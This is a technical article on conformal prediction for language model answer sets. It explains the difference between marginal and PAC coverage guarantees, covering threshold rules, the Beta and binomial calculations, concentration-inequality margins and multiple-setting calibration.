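# Marginal and PAC coverage guarantees for sets of language model answers

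## Prediction sets for language models and the two guarantees

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that a system returns in place of a single answer. Its coverage is the probability that the set contains a correct answer. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods from the late 1990s, turns the output of almost any predictive model into prediction sets with a coverage level the user chooses in advance. The method treats the model as a black box, so it also works with large language models, which assign probabilities to pieces of text. A poor model makes the sets larger but does not reduce their coverage.

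Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to them in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* and found that its uncertainty estimates correlated tightly with prediction accuracy. Suppose a model answering a four-option exam question gives probability 0.48 to A, 0.39 to B, 0.09 to C and 0.04 to D. The system returns A and B, and its makers advertise 90% coverage.

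That figure could mean several things. A student facing this one question would like a 90% chance that the answer is A or B, but no method can offer that for every question without further assumptions or sets too large to be useful. A school that has installed the system would like the sets to contain the correct answer for at least 90% of its students' questions. A PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory) provides this, except for a small, stated chance of an unlucky calibration. Standard conformal prediction gives a weaker, marginal guarantee, which covers only the average over all the systems that the same procedure could have produced, so it can hold whether the school's own system includes the correct answer for 93% of questions or 86%.

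### How split conformal prediction builds the set

The usual version of the method is split conformal prediction, which keeps the data for fitting the model apart from the data for setting the threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, lay out a procedure that comes to this for a language model:

1. Fix a score, a number that grows as a candidate answer fits the question worse. For multiple choice, one minus the model's probability for the option will do.
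2. Take a calibration set: n questions with known correct answers, which played no part in training the model or designing the score. Compute the score of the correct answer to each.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the allowed miss rate, 0.1 for 90% coverage, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, return every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

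With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.30. For the exam question, the set includes A (score 0.52) and B (0.61) but excludes C (0.91) and D (0.96). If the model gives one option a probability of 0.95 on an easier question, the set contains only that option. If it gives all four options a probability of 0.25, the set is empty, which counts as a miss.

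Coverage holds for any score, but the size of the sets depends heavily on which score is used. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice. A score that ranked options at random would still reach 90% coverage, but only by almost always returning nearly all the options.

For the proof, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the correct answers in the calibration set, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the still unknown score of the correct answer to the new question. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and the prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below this threshold. If there are no ties, this is equivalent to Sₙ₊₁ being among the k smallest of all n+1 scores, because at least k calibration scores are smaller than Sₙ₊₁ when it is above the threshold, and at most k−1 are when it is below.

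If the n+1 questions are exchangeable, meaning that they have the same joint distribution in any order, and no scores are tied, then the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the ranking. The coverage is the chance that it takes one of the first k, which is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, the coverage is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound holds with them too.

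The proof also shows why the rule uses n+1. With 20 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, which gives coverage of 19/21, or just over 90%. Using the 18th smallest, because 18 is 90% of 20, would give only 18/21, or 86%. With 8 questions, the threshold would have to be the 9th smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and the system returns every option.

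Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Questions drawn independently from one source are exchangeable, and so are questions drawn without replacement from a fixed pool, even though each draw changes which questions remain. Exchangeability fails when the calibration questions come from one school subject and the new question from another, a case that Kumar and colleagues also examined. It also fails if the model was trained on the calibration questions and their answers. The model then fits those answers better than new ones, so the calibration scores are too low, and so is the threshold.

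### The two guarantees as formulas

Let D stand for the calibration set, (X, Y) for a new question and its correct answer, and C(X) for the prediction set that the system returns once D has fixed the threshold. The marginal guarantee is

Pr[ Y ∈ C(X) ] ≥ 1 − α.

A single probability covers everything here. It ranges over the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new question together, as if each new question came with a freshly calibrated system. The PAC guarantee has two probabilities, one inside the other:

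Pr{ Pr[ Y ∈ C(X) | D ] ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new questions only, with D fixed. It equals the realised coverage, the share of future questions that this particular system will cover. The outer probability is over calibration sets. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the calibration sets a developer might draw produce a system with realised coverage of at least 90%. The formula gives no lower bound on realised coverage for the rest.

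Both formulas take the trained language model as given, as Hulsman (2022) makes explicit in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. In the exam example, the system reads four probabilities from the model and would get the same four if it asked again, but many systems draw whole answers at random and build the set from those draws. Each calibration question then has its own draws, and so does the new question. As long as the system draws in the same way each time, each question and its draws can be treated together as one data point, and the proof above still applies without changes. The probability in the marginal formula is then also taken over all these draws. In the PAC formula, the outer probability covers the calibration draws along with D, and the inner probability covers the draws for the new question.

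Under the marginal guarantee, realised coverage averaged over calibration sets is at least 1−α. An average of 90% can come from a procedure that produces a system with 100% coverage nine times in ten and one with 0% coverage the tenth time. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a similar failure for full conformal prediction, which needs more computation than the split version because it refits the model for every candidate answer. With their contrived score, there is a probability close to α that the system covers no future questions, even though the marginal guarantee holds. Split conformal prediction is less prone to this failure because, with independent data, its realised coverage concentrates around the target as the calibration set grows.

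Conversely, a PAC guarantee always implies a marginal guarantee at a slightly lower level. Hulsman argues that realised coverage is at least 1−α with probability at least 1−δ and is never negative, so its mean is at least (1−α)(1−δ). For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 85.5%. It holds for any method of choosing the threshold, and Hulsman derives a tighter bound for split conformal prediction.

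The PAC guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability, usually that the questions are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose we shuffle a pool of exactly n+1 questions with distinct scores, calibrate on the first n and use the last as the new question. The questions are exchangeable, so marginal coverage holds. But the calibration set determines which question is left, and the system either covers that question or does not. Realised coverage is therefore 0 or 1, and it is 0 with a probability of roughly α, however large n is. A slightly stricter threshold barely lowers that probability. With independent draws, realised coverage would settle near 1−α as n grew, and a slightly stricter threshold would then be enough for the PAC guarantee.

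### Calibration luck, question difficulty and repeated sampling

The probability in a coverage claim can refer to chance in which calibration set was drawn, to the difficulty of the particular question, or to repeated sampling on one fixed prompt. Readers often confuse these, partly because researchers use the term "PAC" for more than one of them.

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) ran split conformal prediction on a standard spam filtering dataset eight times, with different random seeds and a target error rate of 5%. The error rate on the test emails ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Some of that spread is noise from the finite test set, but much of the rest is luck in the data each run used for training and calibration. The outer probability in a PAC guarantee accounts for this kind of luck.

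In the same runs, the error rate also differed between types of message, averaging 6.70% on messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% on messages with many. A larger calibration set would not have closed this gap, because some messages are harder to classify than others and a single threshold for all of them produces more errors on the hard ones. Both the marginal and the PAC guarantee average over new questions, so both allow such gaps. A system with a PAC guarantee of 90% can cover nearly every easy question and keep missing a large share of the hard ones, even with a typical calibration set.

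The student in the opening example wanted input-conditional coverage, a coverage level for one given question. Park's lecture slides, *PAC Conformal Prediction*, show the marginal, input-conditional and PAC formulas together and label the input-conditional one "Hopeless". This verdict applies to guarantees that must hold for any distribution of the data. Some guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions or for broad groups of questions.

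Repeated sampling is different because the question stays fixed. If the model in the example samples its answer from its own probabilities, it will answer A about 48% of the time. Asking it the same question a thousand times would give the school a fairly precise estimate of that percentage, but would not show whether A is correct or how the system will do on other questions.

For some purposes, though, behaviour on one prompt is what matters. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix a prompt and bound the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A classifier or a human moderator labels each answer as harmful or harmless. For their simplest bound, they draw n answers independently and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence bound on an error rate, computed from the binomial distribution. If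 1,000 answers are all harmless, the upper bound on p at 99% confidence is about 0.53%.

Nazeri and colleagues correctly call this a PAC bound. Like the coverage guarantee, it holds with a stated probability over a random sample, and the binomial arithmetic is closely related. But the sample consists of n answers to one prompt, whereas the calibration set consists of n different questions. A bound of 0.53% on one prompt therefore does not limit the harm rate on the next. Nazeri and colleagues make a similar contrast, noting that earlier estimates of harm rates dealt with randomness in the choice of prompt but left out the randomness in the model's answers.

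Their main contribution is a lower bound on p that does not rely on sampling. Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of zero whenever the sample contains no harmful answer, which happened in their example at the less random of two sampling settings. So they search the tree of possible continuations for harmful ones and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to those they find. This sum cannot exceed the total probability of all harmful continuations, so the bound holds with certainty and needs no δ.

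### From tolerance limits to PAC prediction sets

Both coverage guarantees originated in factory quality control and predate language models and conformal prediction. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted a way to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, and in 1941 the Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks developed the theory of tolerance limits in response. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), Wilks showed that two suitably chosen values from a sorted sample enclose at least a specified fraction of the population with a stated probability, whatever continuous distribution the measurements follow.

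*Wilks, S. S.* (Mosteller, 1968) gives the example of measuring ten parts and noting the smallest and largest values. The probability is 0.62 that at least 80% of the whole population lies between them, which is a PAC guarantee with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.38. The ranking argument from the proof above gives the marginal guarantee for the same interval. An eleventh part is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, and nine of those places lie between the extremes of the other ten. The interval therefore contains 9/11 of the population on average, or about 82%. This average alone does not show that the interval contains less than 80% of the population more than a third of the time.

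Statisticians soon gave the two readings separate names. In a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan distinguished intervals that contain a given proportion of the population on average from intervals that contain at least that proportion with a stated probability. The first kind became known as expectation tolerance regions and the second as content tolerance regions. Hulsman lists half a dozen other names for the content version, including training-conditional validity and PAC coverage, which helps explain why the literature can be hard to follow.

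Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and the split version followed in 2002. The standard guarantee was marginal. In 2012 Vovk systematically studied the conditional versions, sorting them by whether they condition on the training data, the object to classify, its label, or some combination of these. Split conformal prediction satisfies a PAC guarantee without modification, at a somewhat looser miss rate than its nominal one, whereas the other conditional versions require changes to the method. Vovk also explained the connection to Wilks's work from the 1940s. Wilks's limits predict where the next number in a sample will fall. Applied to the scores of a calibration set, they predict where the next score will fall, and the candidates with scores in that range make up the prediction set.

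In *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) derived the same guarantee from learning theory. They treated choosing the threshold as a learning problem, with the calibration set as training data and the goal of finding the smallest sets whose true miss rate stays within the limit with probability at least 1−δ. They tested the method on image classification, object tracking in video and a model of a simulated running robot. They note that their central theorem can be shown, with some work, to be equivalent to Vovk's. They added an explicit algorithm for finding the threshold and a way to first correct the overconfident probabilities that deep networks tend to produce.

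## How the calibration data determine the coverage delivered

With unmodified split conformal prediction, the PAC guarantee falls short of the requested coverage by an amount that depends on the size of the calibration set. When the questions are independent and no scores are tied, the probability distribution of realised coverage depends only on the number of calibration questions, n, and the rank, k, of the score used as the threshold. A developer can therefore calculate the chance of too little coverage before collecting any data, and can choose a stricter threshold to make that chance as small as required.

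### The distribution of realised coverage

Let F(s) be the share of all future questions whose correct answer scores s or less. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, and realised coverage is F at that threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues find the distribution of realised coverage by replacing each calibration score Sᵢ with its percentile, Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ). If the scores vary continuously, these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, a new score has a 30% chance of falling among the lowest 30% of scores, whatever the distribution of scores. Since F keeps the scores in the same order, realised coverage is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.

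For the k-th smallest number to lie in a tiny interval at u, one of the n numbers must fall in that interval, k−1 must fall below it and n−k above it. Counting the ways to assign the numbers to these places gives the density

f(u) = n! / [(k−1)! (n−k)!] · u^(k−1) · (1−u)^(n−k).

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1), which matches the marginal coverage from the ranking proof. Its variance is k(n+1−k) / [(n+1)²(n+2)], so for a given coverage target the standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

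The formula does not depend on the language model, the score or the subject of the questions, because only the ranks of the scores matter. Multiplying every score by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten, and the system would cover the same questions. A strong model and a weak one, each calibrated on 100 questions, are equally likely to have an unlucky calibration, although the weak one needs larger sets.

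Scores that come from counting, such as the number of sampled answers that disagree with a candidate, are often tied. Hulsman shows that with ties, realised coverage is no more likely to fall below any given level than the Beta distribution indicates. The guarantees below therefore still hold, but the exact percentages become upper limits.

### A 90% target with 100 calibration questions

With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the ordinary marginal rule takes the 91st smallest score, because 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. Realised coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 91/101, or 90.1%, and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points.

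Realised coverage has a 45% chance of falling below 90%, so a developer who calibrates once and deploys the system is almost as likely to fall short of the advertised figure as to reach it. Most shortfalls are modest, as nine calibration sets in ten lead to realised coverage between about 84.8% and 94.5%. For a school whose students ask 1,000 questions, that range means roughly 55 to 152 misses.

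In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) simulated this setting 10,000 times with artificial prediction errors, and the simulated coverages matched the Beta distribution. They reported that around 46% of systems had coverage below 90% and around 10% had coverage below 86%, compared with exact values of 45.1% and 9.2% from the distribution.

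A larger calibration set narrows the spread of realised coverage but leaves the chance of a shortfall near one half. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.95 points, yet realised coverage is still below 90% for 48.5% of calibration sets. This is because the marginal rule centres the distribution on the target, so about half of it falls below the target at any sample size. The shortfalls become small enough to ignore for many purposes, but a developer who has promised at least 90% coverage will still fall short nearly half the time.

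### The PAC threshold as a number of allowed misses

A calibration question is a miss if its correct answer scores above the threshold. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores and there are no ties, there are exactly n−k misses. The PAC rule limits the number of misses.

To derive it, let q be the score that divides future questions in the desired proportion, with 1−α of correct answers at or below q and α above it. Realised coverage is less than 1−α exactly when the threshold lands below q. For this to happen, at least k of the n calibration scores must be below q, which leaves at most n−k above it. Each calibration score lies above q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number above q follows a binomial distribution. Hence

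Pr[ realised coverage < 1−α ] = Pr[ Bin(n, α) ≤ n−k ].

A PAC guarantee requires the probability that coverage falls below 1−α to be at most δ. The developer finds the largest whole number ℓ for which Pr[ Bin(n, α) ≤ ℓ ] ≤ δ and uses the (n−ℓ)-th smallest score as the threshold. Hulsman proves that, if the scores are distinct, no lower calibration score would give the guarantee for every distribution of the data.

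For n = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the binomial probability is 2.4% for four or fewer misses and 5.8% for five or fewer. Because 5.8% exceeds δ, ℓ = 4 and the threshold is the 96th smallest score. Realised coverage follows a Beta(96, 5) distribution with a mean of 95.0%.

Existing software for split conformal prediction selects the same threshold if the user enters a miss rate of α′ = (ℓ+1)/(n+1), which in this example is 5/101, or just under 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the PAC method as split conformal prediction run at a slightly more cautious nominal level.

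The table compares the two rules in three settings, with δ = 0.05 for the PAC rule. The last column gives the chance, over calibration sets, that realised coverage falls below the target.

| n | Target | Rule | Threshold rank k | Calibration misses | Mean coverage | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | Marginal | 91 | 9 | 90.1% | 2.96 | 45.1% |
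| 100 | 90% | PAC | 96 | 4 | 95.0% | 2.15 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 90% | Marginal | 901 | 99 | 90.0% | 0.95 | 48.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | PAC | 916 | 84 | 91.5% | 0.88 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Marginal | 991 | 9 | 99.0% | 0.31 | 45.7% |
| 1,000 | 99% | PAC | 996 | 4 | 99.5% | 0.22 | 2.9% |

At a 90% target, the PAC rule raises mean coverage by about five points with 100 calibration questions and by one and a half points with 1,000. With 10,000 questions, the limit in Hulsman's tables is 950 misses, for a mean coverage of 90.5%. A normal approximation to the binomial gives the extra coverage as about 1.64 × √(α(1−α)/n) for δ = 0.05, so a calibration set a hundred times larger cuts it to a tenth.

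The 99% target with 1,000 calibration questions allows the same numbers of misses as the 90% target with 100. In both settings, about ten calibration scores should lie in the tail the system may miss, and the precision of the threshold depends mainly on that count. A developer who moves from a 90% to a 99% target therefore needs about ten times as many calibration questions for the same relative precision. The PAC rule roughly halves the average miss rate in both settings, from 9.9% to 5.0% at the 90% target and from 1.0% to 0.5% at the 99% target.

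Higher coverage means larger sets. How much larger depends on how many wrong answers have scores between the two thresholds, which researchers have to measure for each model and task. The coverage calculations assume that the developer fixed the score in advance and calibrated a single threshold. Testing several settings on the same data requires a further correction.

### Small calibration sets

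Below a certain size, a calibration set cannot support the requested guarantee, as in the earlier example with eight questions. The highest threshold it can provide is its largest score, which corresponds to zero misses.

For the marginal guarantee, the largest calibration score is sufficient when n/(n+1) ≥ 1−α. This requires at least 9 calibration questions for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target. For the PAC guarantee, the chance that all n calibration scores fall below q must be at most δ, so (1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ. With δ = 0.05, this requires at least 29 questions for a 90% target and 299 for a 99% target.

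These minimums are roughly 1/α for the marginal guarantee and ln(1/δ)/α for the PAC guarantee. Because δ enters only through its logarithm, greater confidence requires relatively little extra calibration data. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the PAC minimums to 44 for a 90% target and 459 for a 99% target. But raising the target from 90% to 99% multiplies the requirement by about ten.

The marginal guarantee can mean little when a system is calibrated on the fewest questions that allow it, which is nine for 90% coverage. The threshold is then the largest of the nine scores, and mean coverage is exactly 90%, but realised coverage is below 90% for 39% of calibration sets and below 70% for 4%. With 29 questions, using the largest score as the threshold gives mean coverage of 96.7%, and realised coverage is below 90% for 4.7% of calibration sets.

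Above the minimum calibration set size, the number of allowed misses increases in steps. For a 90% target and δ = 0.05, the developer can allow one miss once the set reaches 46 questions. A set of 100 questions allows four misses and gives mean coverage of 95.0%. Adding three questions would allow a fifth miss and lower mean coverage to 94.2%. A developer who can choose the size of the calibration set may benefit from checking how many more questions would allow another miss.

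An entry of zero in the binomial tables does not always mean that the guarantee can be met. Hulsman lists zero allowed misses for n = 100, a 99% target and δ = 0.05, but all 100 scores fall below q with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A developer who used the largest score as the threshold would therefore have a 37% chance of falling short of the target, when only 5% is permitted.

Small calibration sets are common even in projects with plenty of data, since developers often want separate thresholds for separate groups. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues encounter this problem with fast approximations to slow simulations. They want to know the prediction error for each region of an aircraft's surface, but some regions have few data points. A language model developer who calibrates separately for each school subject would have the same problem.

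A December 2025 article proposes stating a minimum acceptable coverage and the confidence with which a single calibrated system will reach it, then searching the Beta distributions for the lowest threshold rank that satisfies both. This is the PAC guarantee, although the article presents it as new, and the search finds the same rank as the binomial rule. The article adds an explanation for engineers and open-source software that works alongside existing conformal prediction libraries. Its equation for the search mistakenly sets the probability of falling short of the minimum coverage equal to the desired confidence, 95% for example, instead of the remaining 5%.

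Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting sets may be too large to be informative, and suggest lowering either the minimum coverage or the confidence. With 100 calibration questions and a 90% minimum, lowering the confidence from 95% to 90% (δ from 0.05 to 0.1) raises the number of allowed misses from four to five. Lowering the minimum to 85% instead, with δ still at 0.05, raises it to eight, one fewer than the ordinary marginal rule allows for a 90% target. A developer with little data may find the lower minimum more useful, because it gives mean coverage of 91% and 95% confidence that realised coverage is at least 85%.

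### Margins from Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

Many papers obtain their PAC guarantee from a general inequality and never compute the binomial probabilities. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, restate Vovk's result in this form. If split conformal prediction runs at a nominal miss rate of α′, then with probability at least 1−δ its realised miss rate is at most

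α′ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

To guarantee a miss rate of at most α, the developer calibrates at the lower rate α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The square root is a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value.

At n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin is 12.2 percentage points. Subtracting it from a permitted miss rate of 10% leaves a negative number, so this method cannot deliver 90% coverage with any finite threshold. The exact rule reaches the same target on the same data while allowing four misses. For a 90% target, the Hoeffding method needs at least 170 calibration questions and the exact rule needs 29. For a 99% target, they need about 15,000 and 299.

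The binomial rule calculates the probability that too few calibration scores lie above q, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound on it. That bound has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where the number of misses varies most. The standard deviation of a single hit-or-miss observation is 0.5 at that rate, 0.3 at an error rate of 10%, and 0.1 at 1%. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take advantage of the smaller variation at low error rates, so it wastes the most data when the target coverage is high.

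Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, derives a margin that does take the error rate into account. "Sample-conditional" is another name for the PAC type of guarantee. Using Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that includes the variance, Duchi shows that realised coverage is at least 1−α−γ with probability at least 1−δ, where

γ = 4L/(3n) + √( (4L/(3n))² + 2α(1−α)L/n ), with L = ln(1/δ).

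For large n, the last term dominates and the margin shrinks in proportion to √(α(1−α)/n), the same rate as the standard deviation of the Beta distribution. When the scores have a density, Duchi also obtains an upper limit, so that realised coverage is within γ of 1−α with probability at least 1−2δ. The upper limit is useful to a developer who wants to avoid needlessly large sets as well as missed answers.

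At n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the new bound's margin γ is 2.8 points, compared with 3.9 for Hoeffding's. At α = 0.01, γ falls to 1.3 points, while Hoeffding's margin is still 3.9. The new bound's advantage also depends on the sample size, although Duchi calls the bound always sharper for small α. At n = 100 and α = 0.1, γ is 12.4 points, slightly worse than Hoeffding's 12.2.

For a fairer comparison, the next table gives the number of calibration misses that each method allows at δ = 0.05 once the developer has lowered the nominal miss rate enough to meet the target.

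| n | Target | Exact binomial rule | Bernstein margin | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4 | 1 | not usable |
| 1,000 | 90% | 84 | 75 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 4 | 1 | not usable |

The Bernstein margin works at n = 100 because γ shrinks as the nominal miss rate falls. At a nominal rate of 1%, γ is 8.7 points, so the total is 9.7%, within the permitted 10%. The exact rule is still better in every row and takes one line of code in most statistical software, so there is little reason to use either inequality for a single threshold and hit-or-miss outcomes.

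The inequalities become valuable when no exact distribution is available. Duchi's main results concern thresholds that vary with features of the question, which a developer might use to even out coverage across groups. If there are d groups, the method fits the thresholds on the calibration data and, with high probability, bounds the miss rate in all the groups at once. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the excess over α for a group that makes up a share p of all questions is at most

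√( α · d · ln(n) / (p·n) ).

The product p·n is the expected number of calibration questions from the group, so the bound is loose for rare groups. Areces and colleagues showed earlier that, for two-sided guarantees, no method of this general form can improve on Duchi's rate by more than logarithmic factors.

In an exploratory experiment, Duchi calibrated an image classifier on 10,000 pictures and measured coverage on slices that each contained a fifth of the test pictures. Over ten repetitions, a single threshold led to considerably more variation in coverage between slices than thresholds that depended on the features. The feature-dependent thresholds fell slightly short of the 90% target overall, which Duchi attributes to a downward bias that grows with the number of features. A slightly higher quantile corrects the bias for a single threshold, but no equally simple correction is known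 for feature-dependent thresholds.

Duchi describes it as an open question whether sample-conditional coverage matters in practice, especially compared with the marginal guarantee of full conformal prediction. For split conformal prediction, the Beta distribution of realised coverage partly answers this question. With a 90% target and 10,000 calibration questions, realised coverage has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which few users would notice. With 100 questions, the standard deviation is 3 points.

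### Converting one guarantee into the other

A developer's system may have one guarantee when a client asks for the other. Any PAC guarantee implies marginal coverage of at least (1−α)(1−δ), so the marginal miss rate is at most α + δ − αδ, or 14.5% for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This bound allows for the possibility that the system misses every question after an unlucky calibration.

Split conformal prediction does much better than this worst case, because an unlucky calibration usually leaves coverage just below the target rather than near zero. Hulsman's tighter conversion gives a marginal miss rate of at most (ℓ+1)/(n+1). With 100 calibration questions, this is 5/101 (about 5.0%), roughly a third of the general bound. A PAC threshold computed by the binomial rule therefore comfortably satisfies the marginal guarantee at the same α in all the settings in the first table.

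Deriving a PAC guarantee from a marginal one is much harder without knowing how the system chose its threshold. The general tool is Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most α, the probability that it reaches a level t is at most α/t. Applying this to the realised miss rate shows that, under a marginal guarantee of 90%, coverage is 80% or lower for at most half of all calibration sets. To get 90% coverage with 95% confidence this way, the developer would need a marginal miss rate of 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

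Markov's inequality cannot be improved without more information. The all-or-nothing system described earlier, which Bian and Barber also use as their worst case, attains the bound when t = 1. For split conformal prediction, the Beta distribution provides that information. With 100 calibration questions and the ordinary 90% rule, the chance that realised coverage is below 80% is 0.23%, while Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 50%.

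The binomial formula also gives the PAC guarantee of a system that has already been calibrated. With 100 calibration questions and a 90% coverage target, the ordinary rule leaves nine misses. The developer finds the smallest miss rate at which nine or fewer misses would have a probability of at most δ. This rate is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for nine errors in 100 trials. For δ = 0.05 it is 15.2%, so the system has a PAC guarantee of 84.8% coverage. According to Hulsman's tables, the guarantee rises to 88.4% with 1,000 calibration questions, 89.5% with 10,000 and 89.8% with 100,000.

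A client who receives a system with a marginal guarantee can therefore make this conversion without the data. The client needs only n, the nominal miss rate and an assurance that the developer used split conformal prediction on independent questions.

### Independence and random splits of a benchmark

Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee but not for the PAC guarantee. The binomial argument for the PAC guarantee treats the calibration scores as independent trials, each with probability α of exceeding q.

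Researchers often test prediction sets by shuffling a benchmark, calibrating on one part and measuring coverage on the rest. The shuffle makes the questions exchangeable, even if people chose them by hand rather than sampling them from a probability distribution. The marginal guarantee therefore holds exactly for a question picked at random from the remaining part. However, the questions are not independent draws, so the binomial rule does not strictly apply.

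For a fixed benchmark, the natural counterpart of realised coverage is the share of questions not used for calibration that the system covers. The distribution of this share depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions with distinct scores, half of them are used for calibration, and the developer uses the PAC threshold with four allowed misses. Coverage of the other 100 questions is below 90% when at least 11 of them score above the threshold. This happens exactly when no more than four of the 15 highest scores in the benchmark belong to calibration questions, which has a probability of 5.2% under a random split.

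The binomial rule's 2.4% risk is correct for an unlimited supply of independent questions, but the risk for the 100 questions that remain here is above the permitted 5%. Allowing three calibration misses instead of four would bring this risk below 3%. The gap between the binomial figure and the actual risk shrinks as the number of remaining questions grows.

The same effect widens the spread of test results when the data are independent. Hulsman shows that measured coverage on a finite test set follows a beta-binomial distribution, which combines random variation from the calibration sample with sampling noise from the test questions. For the ordinary 90% rule with 100 calibration and 100 test questions, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 4.2 points, compared with 3.0 for realised coverage. Counting the random splits with measured coverage below 90% therefore misstates how often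 realised coverage is below 90%, and Hulsman proposes a correction for the test noise.

Evaluations often report mean coverage over many random splits. A mean close to 90% supports the marginal guarantee, but the mean could be the same whether coverage on individual splits ranged from 89% to 91% or from 80% to 100%. To check a PAC guarantee, a researcher also has to report how coverage varies from split to split.

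Independence can also fail because of how a method uses its data. In split conformal prediction, the trained model stays fixed, so independent questions have independent scores. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, which refits the model with one data point left out at a time, let the data points influence one another's scores. Bian and Barber prove that the jackknife+ has no general PAC guarantee either. Liang and Barber (2025) show in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* that both methods regain a guarantee of this type if the model's predictions barely change when some training data change.

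For language models, related questions are a more likely source of trouble. A reading test may ask several questions about each passage, and a set of programming problems may contain many variants of one template. In an extreme case, a calibration set has 20 independent passages with five questions each, and all questions on a passage have the same score. The binomial rule allows four misses in 100 questions, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. The five highest scores belong to one passage and are equal, so the threshold is also the highest of only 20 independent scores. For questions on new passages, the chance that realised coverage is below 90% is therefore 0.9²⁰, or 12%, instead of the calculated 2.4%. A developer who counted passages instead of questions would have n = 20, below the minimum of 29 for this guarantee.

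## Calibrating several settings at once

A language model system that samples its answers usually has several thresholds to set. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, tune three: a quality cut-off that rejects unlikely answers, a filter that drops near-duplicates, and a rule for when to stop sampling. The binomial rule for a single threshold works because raising the threshold can only add answers to the set. But when several thresholds interact, raising one of them can either increase or decrease coverage.

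Suppose the system draws answers until the quality scores of those it has kept total at least 0.8, or until it has drawn three. For one question, its three draws would be a wrong answer with quality 0.3, a wrong answer with quality 0.5 and a correct answer with quality 0.6. With no quality cut-off, the system stops after two draws, so its set contains no correct answer. With a cut-off of 0.4, it rejects the first answer, draws all three and keeps the correct one. With a cut-off of 0.7, it rejects all three and returns an empty set.

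A developer might try many combinations of settings on the calibration set and, among those with an observed miss rate within the limit, deploy the one that gives the smallest answer sets. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) explain in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that this gives no guarantee, because the search favours combinations that did well by chance. Suppose 20 combinations all have a true miss rate of 15%. Each has a 9.9% chance of producing ten or fewer misses on 100 calibration questions. If their results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one appeared to meet a 10% limit. In practice the combinations are tested on the same questions, so their results are correlated and the chance is lower, but the developer doesn't know by how much.

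### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a setting as a series of statistical tests. The risk of a setting is its expected loss on a future question. For prediction sets, the loss is 1 if the set contains no correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the miss rate. The method has five steps:

1. Fix a finite grid of settings before looking at the calibration data. Each setting is a full combination, such as a quality cut-off of 0.4, a similarity limit of 0.8 and a stopping total of 0.9.
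2. For each setting, state the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
3. Run the system on the n calibration questions at that setting, count the misses m, and compute the p-value Pr[ Bin(n, α) ≤ m ]. A setting whose risk exceeds α has at most this probability of producing so few misses.
4. Apply a correction for multiple tests, which keeps the chance of accepting even one setting with a risk above α at or below δ.
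5. Deploy any of the accepted settings.

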